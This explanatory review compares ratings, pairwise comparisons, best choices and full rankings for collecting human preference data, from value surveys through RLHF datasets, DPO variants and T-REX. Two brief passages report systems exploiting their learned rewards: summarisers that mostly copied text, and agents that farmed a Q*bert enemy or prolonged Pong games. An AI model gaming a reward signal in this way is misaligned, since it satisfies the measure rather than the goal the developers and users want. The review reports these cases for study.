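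The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Benevolence, for example, is opposite achievement and power. His original survey uses ratings from −1, for a value the person opposes, to 7, for one of supreme importance. Unlike a ranking, these ratings can distinguish opposition from low priority. In practice, most people rate most values as at least somewhat important.

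Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. They found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism were consistently the most important values on average, and power, tradition and stimulation the least important. The order was similar among teachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Because these are averages, tradition could come near the bottom in a country even if a tenth of the people there put it first.

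In 2008, Lee, Soutar and Louviere replaced the ratings with best-worst choices from sets of values. Their version reproduced Schwartz's circle and took significantly less time than the original. Full rankings, by contrast, usually take longer than ratings, about three times as long according to an estimate cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children*. But the original survey has more than 50 items to rate, so its length may account for much of the time saved.

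Lee, Sneddon and colleagues later built a version for a finer set of 19 values in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*. Three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, supported the circle and an additional value, animal welfare. Best-worst scores also have a fixed sum, because in each set the value chosen as best gains a point and the value chosen as worst loses one. However, the format is unlikely to have produced the circle, since studies using ratings had already found it in many samples.

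### Predicting what people do

Researchers could compare how well each format measures values by testing which one better predicts behaviour, but the evidence is mixed and much of it is indirect. The 44 per cent in the child-qualities experiment shows that rankings are more closely related to people's backgrounds, but it does not show that they predict how parents raise their children. The same report cites earlier studies of Rokeach's values in which rankings were slightly more stable over time but ratings had somewhat better predictive validity. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) also presented evidence that ratings were more valid.

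Best-worst choices have done well in comparisons with ratings, but these comparisons often judge both methods by how well they match other survey answers. In *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues compared the methods across four countries and found more significant correlations between people's values and the benefits they wanted from a holiday when they used best-worst choices. However, people who consistently say they value excitement and want an exciting holiday might still go to the same quiet beach every year.

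*Food Values* (Lusk and Briggeman, 2009) used best-worst choices to measure 11 values that people might consider when buying food. Safety, nutrition, taste and price were among the most important on average, and fairness, tradition and origin were among the least, with large differences between people. These values were significantly related to both people's stated preferences for organic food and their revealed preferences, which are inferred from what they actually choose. The relationship need not involve the values people consider least important, since a shopper who puts safety first might buy organic food whatever they put last.

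## How developers have collected preference data for language models

Language-model developers have used most of the same formats as researchers who study human values. OpenAI, for example, moved from best choices to pairwise comparisons to full rankings between 2019 and 2022, mainly because of cost and quality control.

### OpenAI's three formats

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), freelancers hired through the labeling company Scale AI saw four continuations of a story, or four summaries of a text, and picked the best. Showing four options let them compare more answers for each prompt they read. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information, but the team found it hard to tell good labelers from bad ones. Careful labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores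 drifted as the model's writing changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

Ziegler and colleagues found that about 5,000 choices of the best output were enough to teach a language model a cheerful or descriptive style. They used up to 60,000 to train it to summarize, and the resulting model mostly copied sentences from the original text. Labelers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking whether summaries were copied, because this is a fast way to avoid choosing inaccurate ones.

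In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues switched to having labelers compare pairs of summaries. Before reading the original post, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant. They then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary labelers preferred, and used the confidence ratings mainly to select reliable answers for testing it.

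They also tried removing low-confidence answers from the training data. The reward model learned less from these than from confident answers, but it did worse without them. Leaving out labelers who often disagreed with others did not help either. This fits the earlier calculation, in which noisy lower ranks could still improve an estimate when data were limited.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they chose this method to speed up data collection. Before ranking the responses, the contractors scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They had already read every response by then, so ranking probably added little work.

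The InstructGPT rankings covered 33,207 training prompts, which would yield about 199,000 pairs if every ranking had four responses and 1.2 million if every ranking had nine. Measured by Fisher information, and assuming responses of equal strength, these rankings would be as informative as 127,000 to 410,000 independent comparisons. By the same measure, Ziegler and colleagues' 60,000 best choices were as informative as 90,000 comparisons. The InstructGPT figures assume that contractors ordered the bad responses as carefully as the good ones.

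The interface encouraged labelers to tie responses of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training. This can make preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 40 per cent of labelers prefer response A, 10 per cent prefer response B and 50 per cent call it a tie. The odds for A are 4 to 1 if the ties are dropped, but less than 2 to 1 if each tie counts as half a vote for each response.

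### One ranking as one training item

At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the reward model trained on each response eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, fitting the training pairs too closely and predicting new preferences less well.

They solved this by treating all K(K−1)/2 pairs from a prompt's K responses as a single training item. The reward model scores each response once, and a single training update then uses all the pairs. The loss for a prompt is the average of the usual Bradley-Terry loss over its pairs.

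For nine responses, this takes nine scorings instead of the 72 needed to score both responses in each of the 36 pairs. The overfitting stopped, and the model became more accurate on new data. Both versions used the same contractors' answers, so the overfitting came from repeating the text and is not evidence for or against noise in the lower ranks.

Averaging over the pairs also gives every prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, although it holds about three times as much information. Summing instead would make it count six times as much. When the responses are nearly equal in strength, giving the longer ranking about three times the weight produces the most accurate estimates, so neither method is ideal.

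### Rankings by volunteers, groups and a language model

OpenAssistant was a public project to build an open chatbot from volunteers' work. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people wrote prompts and replies, labelled them for quality, and ranked two or more replies to the same message. The project was already collecting rankings for quality control and spam filtering, so it used them to train reward models too.

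OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by people, while InstructGPT's contractors ranked the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning improved the OpenAssistant models less consistently than it improved InstructGPT, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the source of the ranked replies was part of the reason.

One group of developers combined several volunteers' rankings of the same replies using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule by Nicolaus Tideman. The standard rule counts how many people prefer each reply to each other reply, then accepts the majority results from the most lopsided to the closest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted.

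| Volunteers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. These results form a cycle. The rule accepts the first two and skips the third, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

A reward model trained on this ranking would learn that A is better than C, although five of the nine volunteers preferred C. Merging also removes the record of which opinions came from the same person. The volunteers were also an unusual group, since 89 per cent identified as male and a few very active users contributed much of the data.

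The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, keeps people's preferences separate for longer. It helps small groups find common ground on political questions. Each member writes an opinion, a language model drafts statements for the whole group, and the members rank them. The researchers used such rankings to train a reward model that predicts from a person's written opinion how that person would rank new statements. Another voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The lower ranks matter because the rule compares every pair of statements, so a statement that many members rank last is unlikely to win.

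Long rankings are much cheaper when a language model does the ranking. The chatbot Starling learned from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses to each prompt. According to *RED* (2024), GPT-4 ranked all seven. Each ranking orders 21 pairs without taking an annotator's time, but it reflects GPT-4's judgement, which may differ most from people's where people disagree with each other.

### What people see in recent datasets

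Commercial developers keep much of the data they collect private. Kilcher and colleagues note that high-quality feedback data often remain proprietary, and Lambert says that leading research on training is often hidden within large companies. The public datasets therefore show only part of current practice.

PRISM is one of the most detailed preference datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 people talked to language models, often about controversial subjects. Each person wrote an opening prompt and rated responses from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, but the researchers hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on particular values, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and the person rated two of its responses at each later turn.

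An analyst can use these ratings to rank the four opening responses and to see how far apart their scores are. Each rating is linked to the rater's anonymous ID and profile, so an analyst can also check which preferences go together.

Nvidia also used ratings for its Nemotron-4 model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a dataset of 10,000 human annotations called HelpSteer2 and a reward model that predicts scores for several qualities of a response. Nvidia used separate scores because, according to the report, they help distinguish real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. The reward model had the highest accuracy on the main part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so ratings can work well despite the problems that Ziegler and colleagues had with them.

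Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues explain that the responses people see can limit what they reveal about their preferences. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every response is secular, no choice or ranking among them will show that a person would have preferred a religious one.

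Zhang and colleagues had language models write sets of four responses to everyday prompts and checked which values each set covered. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When they asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They used this approach to generate the responses for the Community Alignment dataset. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets, so researchers can measure disagreement directly.

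In a separate survey by the same team, 15,000 people picked one of four responses to each of 20 prompts. Two responses took opposite sides on a value, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. The main analysis counted the balanced response as the midpoint between the two sides, though a person who picked it might lean strongly towards one of them. It also discarded every case in which someone picked the default answer. If people had ranked all four responses, their lower ranks would have shown which side they leaned towards, even when they ranked the balanced or default response first.

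Public comparison sites mostly show responses in pairs. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, visitors type a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a leaderboard of language models. Visitors choose the prompts, so the results reflect what they like to ask.

| Project | Who judged | What they reported | What the published ranking or training used |
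|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers | Best of 4 | The best choice |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers | Better of 2, with confidence | Which was better |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Ranking of 4 to 9, with ties | All pairs except ties |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | Ranking of 2 or more | One merged ranking |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | Ranking of 7 | Pairs, in the case of *RED* |

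### Agreement between annotators

Three of these projects reported how often two people gave the same answer. Two people who pick at random agree a quarter of the time when choosing the best of four, but half the time when choosing between two. The last column of the table adjusts for this, so 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Project | Format | Agreement between labelers | Adjusted for chance |
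|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | Best of 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Best of 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Pair | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, contractors who supplied training data | Ranking | 73% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, other contractors | Ranking | 77% | 0.55 |

(The figures for Ziegler and colleagues come from their appendix. Their main text gives the same two percentages as the agreement between the researchers and the labelers.)

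Pairs and rankings seem to do better than best choices here, but adjusting for chance doesn't make the formats fully comparable. Suppose everyone follows the Plackett-Luce model and four responses have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1. Two people would then pick the same best response 34 per cent of the time, agree on a random pair 59 per cent of the time, and give identical full rankings 7 per cent of the time. After adjusting for chance, agreement is 0.13 for best choices and 0.18 for pairs, even though the people and their preferences are the same.

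When Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs, they also used larger models, trained their labelers more thoroughly, answered the labelers' questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. The researchers agreed with each other 61 per cent of the time when choosing the best of four Reddit summaries in 2019, and 73 per cent of the time when comparing pairs in 2020. After adjusting for chance, their agreement was about the same in both formats (0.48 and 0.46), while the hired labelers improved a lot. This suggests that the closer supervision mattered, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out an effect of the format.

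Agreement varied greatly even within one format. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, it ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest. That range is much wider than the gap between their project and InstructGPT. The InstructGPT contractors with the highest agreement, 77 per cent, had not taken the screening test that the others had passed.

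Labelers can agree with each other and still produce bad data. If they all reward copying, for example, they will agree but miss what the developer wanted them to judge. On questions of value, developers who aim for agreement may also exclude the people whose preferences they most need to learn.

### Labeling time

Comparing formats requires knowing how long each one takes, but these projects report very little about time. Stiennon and colleagues say that their training data, which contains 64,832 comparisons, took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means between 2,000 and 9,000 hours, each comparison took roughly two to eight minutes. This probably includes time spent writing down what each summary seemed to mean, which a simpler interface would not require.

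Ouyang and colleagues say that rankings sped up the collection of comparisons but don't say by how much. Ziegler and colleagues note that the number of answers used understates the cost, because finding good labelers means paying for test questions and for answers that are thrown away.

### Why pairs became the common format

Developers' written reasons for using comparisons are mostly reasons to prefer them to ratings, and they support rankings as much as pairs. Ziegler and colleagues found ratings hard to check, and Stiennon and colleagues cited earlier research in favour of comparisons. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which reused Stiennon and colleagues' data, calls comparing two summaries more reliable than rating each one separately.

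Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models says the team chose pairs over other formats because they allowed it to collect answers on a wider variety of prompts. This is a sensible aim because a reward model has to score responses to prompts outside its training data. The Fisher figures don't measure this benefit.

The other likely reasons are inferences. One is that responses have become longer. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers read posts of up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and summaries of up to 75. At those lengths, going from two summaries to four raised the reading from 650 to 800 tokens, or 23 per cent, while the information in a best choice rose by 50 per cent. With a chat prompt of 200 tokens and responses of 400, the same change raises the reading by 80 per cent, so pairs give more information per token read than best choices from four. A full ranking of the four responses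 would still be more efficient than a pair, giving 3.8 times as much information for 1.8 times as much reading.

Training software is probably another reason developers collect pairs. The standard loss for reward models and the usual form of DPO both take pairs, so developers often split longer rankings into pairs, as *RED* did with the rankings in Nectar. A team that expects to train on pairs has less reason to collect anything else, even though splitting a ranking loses little of its information about a shared scale.

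In conversations, developers also have a reason to show people only a few responses per turn, since the conversation can continue from only one. In PRISM, people rated up to four responses at the start but only two at each later turn.

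## Training experiments that vary the answer format

The direct way to compare answer formats is to keep the base model and prompts fixed, change only the format, and see which trained model is better. Few teams have done this, and in nearly every case the answers came from software rather than people.

### Best choices and short rankings in DPO

Tang and Feng ran the most detailed comparison. Their method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), extends DPO from pairwise choices to best choices from larger menus and top-k rankings. It puts DPO's implied scores into a formula for the probability of each answer and trains the model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. One such formula, Plackett-Luce (the logit formula), reduces to ordinary DPO when the menu has two options.

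The other formula is a Mallows-type model with an unusual distance measure, the reverse major index, which compares only neighbouring options in a person's ranking. On a menu of four, a neighbouring pair that reverses the central ranking adds 3 to the distance at the top, 2 in the middle and 1 at the bottom. The probability that an option is chosen as best then depends only on how many options on the menu rank above it in the central ranking. If that ranking is A, B, C, D and φ is 0.5, people pick them as best 53, 27, 13 and 7 per cent of the time. Removing B lowers the odds of A against C from 4:1 to 2:1, so the model does not assume IIA.

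Tang and Feng chose this distance because it gives simple formulas, but it has some odd consequences. The rankings B, C, D, A and B, A, C, D each have only one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, at the bottom in the first and at the top in the second. Under the model, someone who prefers B to A is therefore four times as likely to give the first ranking, which puts A last, as the second, which only swaps A and B.

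To train a language model, Tang and Feng turn the distance into a smooth penalty for scoring a worse response above a better one. The table shows the penalty's weight on each pair in a menu of five responses.

| Places compared | Best choice | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1st and each of 3rd, 4th, 5th | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
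| 2nd and each of 4th, 5th | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3rd and 5th | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4th and 5th | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under this formula, an experiment that varies k, the number of top responses ranked, changes the kind of comparison as well as the amount of information. With best choices, the model learns by comparing the best response with each of the others, but with top-4 rankings it learns only by comparing adjacent responses in the ranking.

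The logit loss adjusts the model's scores more strongly the more they contradict the answer, whereas the Mallows-type loss adjusts them most when two scores are close and hardly at all when they strongly contradict the answer. The Mallows-type loss therefore limits the damage from wrong labels, but it can also leave the model's own mistakes uncorrected.

### Results by rank depth

Tang and Feng had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback collection. Skywork, a reward model, scored the responses, and the scores gave a full ranking of the five. Tang and Feng shortened this ranking to produce the other formats. For the pairwise data, they kept only the best and worst responses.

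They tested the trained models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and compares answers with those of an older GPT-4. GPT-4.1-mini judged which answer was better on both benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

| Formula and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
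|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Mallows-type, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-type, best choice | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-type, top 2 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| Mallows-type, top 3 | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Mallows-type, top 4 (a full ranking) | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| Logit, best choice | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Logit, top 2 | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
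| DPO, all pairs from the top 2 | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |

Tang and Feng conclude that a short ranking is best, because lower places are harder to order and may add noise. The unadjusted win rates are weak evidence for this. Each has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.4 if the errors are independent. Top-2 rankings beat best choices by 1.8 points and full rankings by 1.9. For a gap of 1.8 points to be twice its standard error, the benchmark would need about 5,300 questions instead of 805. The true error of a difference may be somewhat smaller, because all the models answered the same questions. On Arena-Hard, top-3 rankings scored highest, but the 95 per cent intervals extend about two points either way and cover the scores at all four depths.

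The length-adjusted win rates look more decisive, with stated errors of only about 0.3 points. Top-2 rankings beat best choices by 2.8 points and full rankings by 2.0. But top-2 rankings trail best choices in Tang and Feng's other comparisons, by 1.2 points under the logit formula and by 0.7 under the Mallows-type formula with menus of three, where a top-2 ranking is a full ranking. The stated errors reflect the limited number of test questions but not the variation from training the same model again, which could account for differences of this size.

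The result also depends on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, the Mallows-type model trained on best-against-worst pairs scored highest, at 27.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 for top-2 rankings and 25.4 for best choices. These gaps are also within the margins of error.

Changing the formula had a larger effect than changing the format. Top-2 rankings with the Mallows-type formula beat DPO by 12.8 points on the unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 measure, but 8.5 of those points came from using the new formula on the same pairs. Adjusting for length shrinks the 12.8-point lead to 0.7 points. The new formula seems to have led the model to write longer answers, which the judge scored higher.

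### Why splitting the rankings failed

The lowest scores in the table come from splitting each top-2 ranking into the seven pairs it implies and training with DPO. Training on the same rankings with the logit formula scored 9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. The theorems on efficiency cannot explain the gap, because they imply that splitting loses only a little information. A lack of data cannot explain it either, since DPO did better with one pair per prompt than with seven.

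Overfitting from repetition is a more likely cause, and it also affected InstructGPT's first reward model. The top two responses each appear in four of the seven pairs, so the model trains on the same text several times in one pass. Training took Tang and Feng 11.5 hours on the split rankings, 1.5 hours on one pair per prompt, and 3.5 hours with the logit formula. The 11.5 hours is about what one would expect if the software treated each pair as a separate example. The choice of pairs may also have mattered, because only one of the seven contrasts the best response with the worst.

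### What a reward model's rankings leave out

Tang and Feng suggest that lower ranks burden annotators. This may be true, but their experiment does not test it. The Skywork model scores each response separately, so fatigue and boredom do not affect its scores. A full ranking takes no more work than a best choice, because both require scoring all five responses.

The lower ranks could still be less useful. All five responses come from the same model, and those in the middle may differ so little that their order is close to arbitrary. The reward model may also be less accurate for poor responses than for good ones. Tang and Feng did not measure either effect.

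A single reward model also has a single scale of preferences, so there were no disagreements between groups of people for the lower ranks to reveal. The proofs about divided populations show that lower ranks help most when they reveal such disagreements. Li and colleagues included groups that disagreed in their artificial data, and longer rankings helped a great deal in that case.

The benchmarks also limit the test because they count how often one model's answer beats another's. A model that had learned from full rankings to avoid the most harmful responses would score only slightly higher for replacing terrible losing answers with mediocre ones.

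### Rankings of images in robot training

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared ranking images in pairs with ranking them in groups of three, four and five. A simulated robot arm tried to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret pictures, ranked images of these attempts by how close the arm was to finishing the task. The rankings trained a reward model, which then trained the arm.

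Every method in the table used four questions in each of 182 rounds, 728 in total. For rankings, Katkuri and colleagues tried both the full Plackett-Luce formula and splitting each ranking into pairs. The table shows the trained arm's average success rate over five training runs.

| Labels | Implied pairs | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, full formula | 2,184 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
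| Rankings of 3, split | 2,184 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, full formula | 4,368 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split | 4,368 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, full formula | 7,280 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, split | 7,280 | 89% | 47% | 7% |

The full formula did better than splitting in three of the nine matched comparisons, and its average success rate was slightly lower (52 against 54 per cent). Katkuri and colleagues highlight the button task with rankings of five, where the full formula succeeded 26 per cent of the time and splitting 7 per cent, with a p-value of 0.045. Nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37 per cent of the time even if there were no real differences, and this p-value rises to 0.405 after correction for multiple tests.

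Rankings of five implied ten times as many pairs as the pairwise questions but produced no clear gain. This is surprising if the Fisher figures are right, since they make a ranking of five worth 5.4 comparisons. The experiment may have been too small to show the benefit, as the standard errors run from 3 to 22 percentage points. The model may also have ranked five images less accurately than two. Katkuri and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure label accuracy. More accurate labels could have helped on two of the tasks, because an oracle baseline that did not learn from preferences closed the door every time and pressed the button in 88 per cent of tests.

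They also tried asking for only one ranking of three per round on the drawer task. This took 182 questions, which implied 546 pairs. The arm succeeded 49 per cent of the time with the full formula and 55 per cent with splitting, compared with 89 per cent for 728 pairwise questions. Individual runs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and the gap between the full formula and pairwise questions was not statistically significant.

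### Equal questions, equal pairs or equal time

A comparison is fair only if the formats have the same budget, and experimenters can define the budget in several ways. The table shows how the definition affects which format wins in theory. It compares the formats by Fisher information, assuming the responses are equally strong, and the full-ranking format has 1,000 rankings of five responses in every row.

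| What the formats have in common | Pairs | Best of 5 | Full ranking of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions | 500 | 800 | 2,717 |
| 5,000 responses shown | 1,250 | 800 | 2,717 |
| 7,000 comparisons made to reach the answers | 3,500 | 1,400 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 implied pairs | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,717 |

Full rankings do better than pairs when an experiment equalises the number of questions or responses, but worse when it equalises the number of comparisons. The third row assumes that people sort five responses by comparing two at a time, which takes up to seven comparisons even with an efficient method. The implied pairs in the last row provide overlapping evidence, so equalising them puts rankings at a severe disadvantage.

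Katkuri and colleagues used the same number of questions for each format, as did Lee and colleagues, who found that longer rankings reduced the error. Tang and Feng used the same number of prompts and scored responses for each format. With five responses per prompt, each best choice implied four pairs and each full ranking implied ten. Their pairwise data consisted of the best and worst of the five responses. A human annotator would have to identify both to produce such a pair, which makes it a best-worst choice with the three middle responses discarded. Tang and Feng did not test ordinary comparisons of two random responses.

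This affects their claim about efficiency. They report that training on top-2 rankings for about 40 per cent of the prompts matched DPO trained on all of them. If each DPO pair had come from only two responses, both methods would have needed about the same number of responses, because five responses to each of 40 per cent of the prompts averages two per prompt overall.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) show how the choice of budget can reverse a result. Their labelers chose the better of two groups of video clips of a simulated robot, and the software turned each answer into several pairwise preferences. The study did not compare rankings with best choices.

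In the first simulation, each format had 400 questions, which produced 1,209 preferences from groups and 400 from pairs. The robots trained on groups scored 41 per cent higher on average, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). When the researchers limited both formats to the same number of preferences, groups did significantly worse than pairs (p = 0.035). Each group answer yielded about three preferences, so under this limit the group format had about a third as many answers to learn from.

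Kompatscher and colleagues also gave both formats equal time. Ten people who work with reinforcement learning each spent 21 minutes comparing pairs and 21 minutes using a groupwise tool. They produced 87 per cent more preferences with the groupwise tool, and 10.8 per cent of these were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent for pairs. Robots trained on the groupwise preferences scored higher in seven of the ten cases, but the average difference was not statistically significant. The groupwise tool also let people browse all the clips and choose which to compare, so the format alone may not explain the gain. Some participants found the groupwise tool more tiring.

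Experimenters need to time raters because they can't assume that every comparison takes equally long. The 2022 study *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* had raters order 50 medical images, either by comparing all 1,225 pairs or by comparing about 209 pairs picked by a sorting algorithm. Raters spent much less time on each comparison when they had to do all 1,225, possibly because they knew how many were left.

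Longer rankings also leave less of the budget for new prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined this trade-off in test data for reward models, using simulated annotators who sorted responses by pairwise comparison. The study fixed the number of comparisons and measured how well a reward model's accuracy on the test data predicted the performance of a language model that relied on it. More responses per prompt improved these predictions when the language model wrote several responses and the reward model picked the best, but with a small budget the benefit soon faded. When the reward model guided reinforcement learning, extra responses made little difference.

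### Ties and errors in the training rankings

Longer rankings may also help less than expected because they force an order on responses that are equally good. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, of which four are correct. A strict ranking orders all 28 pairs, but the order is meaningful only for the 16 pairs with one correct and one wrong solution, and arbitrary for the other 12.

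Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, avoid this by putting tied responses in the same layer. Their method, GraphDPO, trains the model to prefer each response to those in lower layers, and ignores pairs within a layer. On maths and programming problems, it did better than both ordinary DPO and methods that need a strict ranking. Part of the gain may come from the verified solution that the method can also add to the top of the ranking. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so the experiments do not show how well people can tell a real tie from a slight preference.

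Rankings can also contain errors. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, mix the usual Plackett-Luce loss with the loss for the ranking that the model currently finds least likely:

loss = (1 − ρ) × loss for the recorded ranking + ρ × loss for the least likely ranking

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the developer distrusts the labels. The least likely ranking always runs from the lowest score to the highest, so the software can find it by sorting. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1 and the recorded ranking is A, B, C, the loss is 0.97 for that ranking and 3.04 for the least likely one, C, B, A. With ρ = 0.1, the combined loss is 1.17. The extra term grows as the scores move apart, so it discourages the model from becoming too confident in any ranking.

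Wu and colleagues found that this correction did little harm when the labels were clean and helped when they deliberately corrupted them, especially when the errors were severe and near the top. It also made longer lists more reliable when a reward model ranked the responses during training. Errors in first place can therefore do serious damage too, and collecting only best choices does not prevent them.

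### The missing comparison with people

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on people's full rankings and another on people's top choices from the same menus. Kompatscher and colleagues come closest, but they compared groups with pairs, and they told participants what a robot should do, so the answers did not express personal preferences.

A developer who already has human rankings could truncate them, as Tang and Feng did with a reward model's rankings. This would show whether people's lower ranks improve a model or make it worse. It would not show how much time people save by stopping early, or whether they choose differently when they know they won't be asked for a second choice. To find that out, the developer would have to randomly assign annotators to choose or to rank, record how long they take, and train a model on each group's answers, using the same number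 of annotation hours for both.

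## Experiments on what low-ranked options teach a model

The bottom of a ranking can give a learner examples of poor behaviour, identify the worst of them, and put the others in order. Choosing only the best option also supplies the poor examples, since everything the annotator passed over is worse than the winner. Choosing both the best and the worst also identifies the worst example, but only a full ranking gives the whole order. Experiments often change more than one of these kinds of information at once, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't.

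### Doing better than the demonstrator

The strongest case for ranking poor options comes from video games and simulated robots. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations (recorded attempts at a task). Earlier methods for inferring a reward from behaviour usually chose one that made the demonstrations nearly optimal, which gave the trained system little incentive to outperform the demonstrator. T-REX instead infers a reward that explains why some attempts rank above others.

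A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of an attempt, and the attempt's score is the sum of these rewards. The network trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of attempts, usually short clips of them. Reinforcement learning then trains a new agent to maximize the learned reward.

Suppose three robots cover 1, 2 and 3 metres before falling over, and a person ranks them from worst to best in that order. Distance explains the ranking, and by that measure 10 metres would be better than any of these attempts. The lower ranks help to rule out other explanations. With 12 ranked attempts, a feature that varies at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being highest in the best attempt, but only a 1 in 479 million chance of matching the whole order.

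For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 attempts by an agent at different stages of its training. They ranked the attempts by true score and hid the score display from the network.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
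| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled the demonstration's score in four of them. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. In two of three robot simulations, robots trained with T-REX also travelled significantly further than those in the demonstrations, even when T-REX learned from only nine poor attempts.

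T-REX failed to extrapolate in Hero, where it scored zero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. The very high Q*bert score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learned reward matched the true score poorly. The agent had learned to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, which none of the demonstrations showed. A simulated four-legged robot did worse than its best demonstration in one of two tests.

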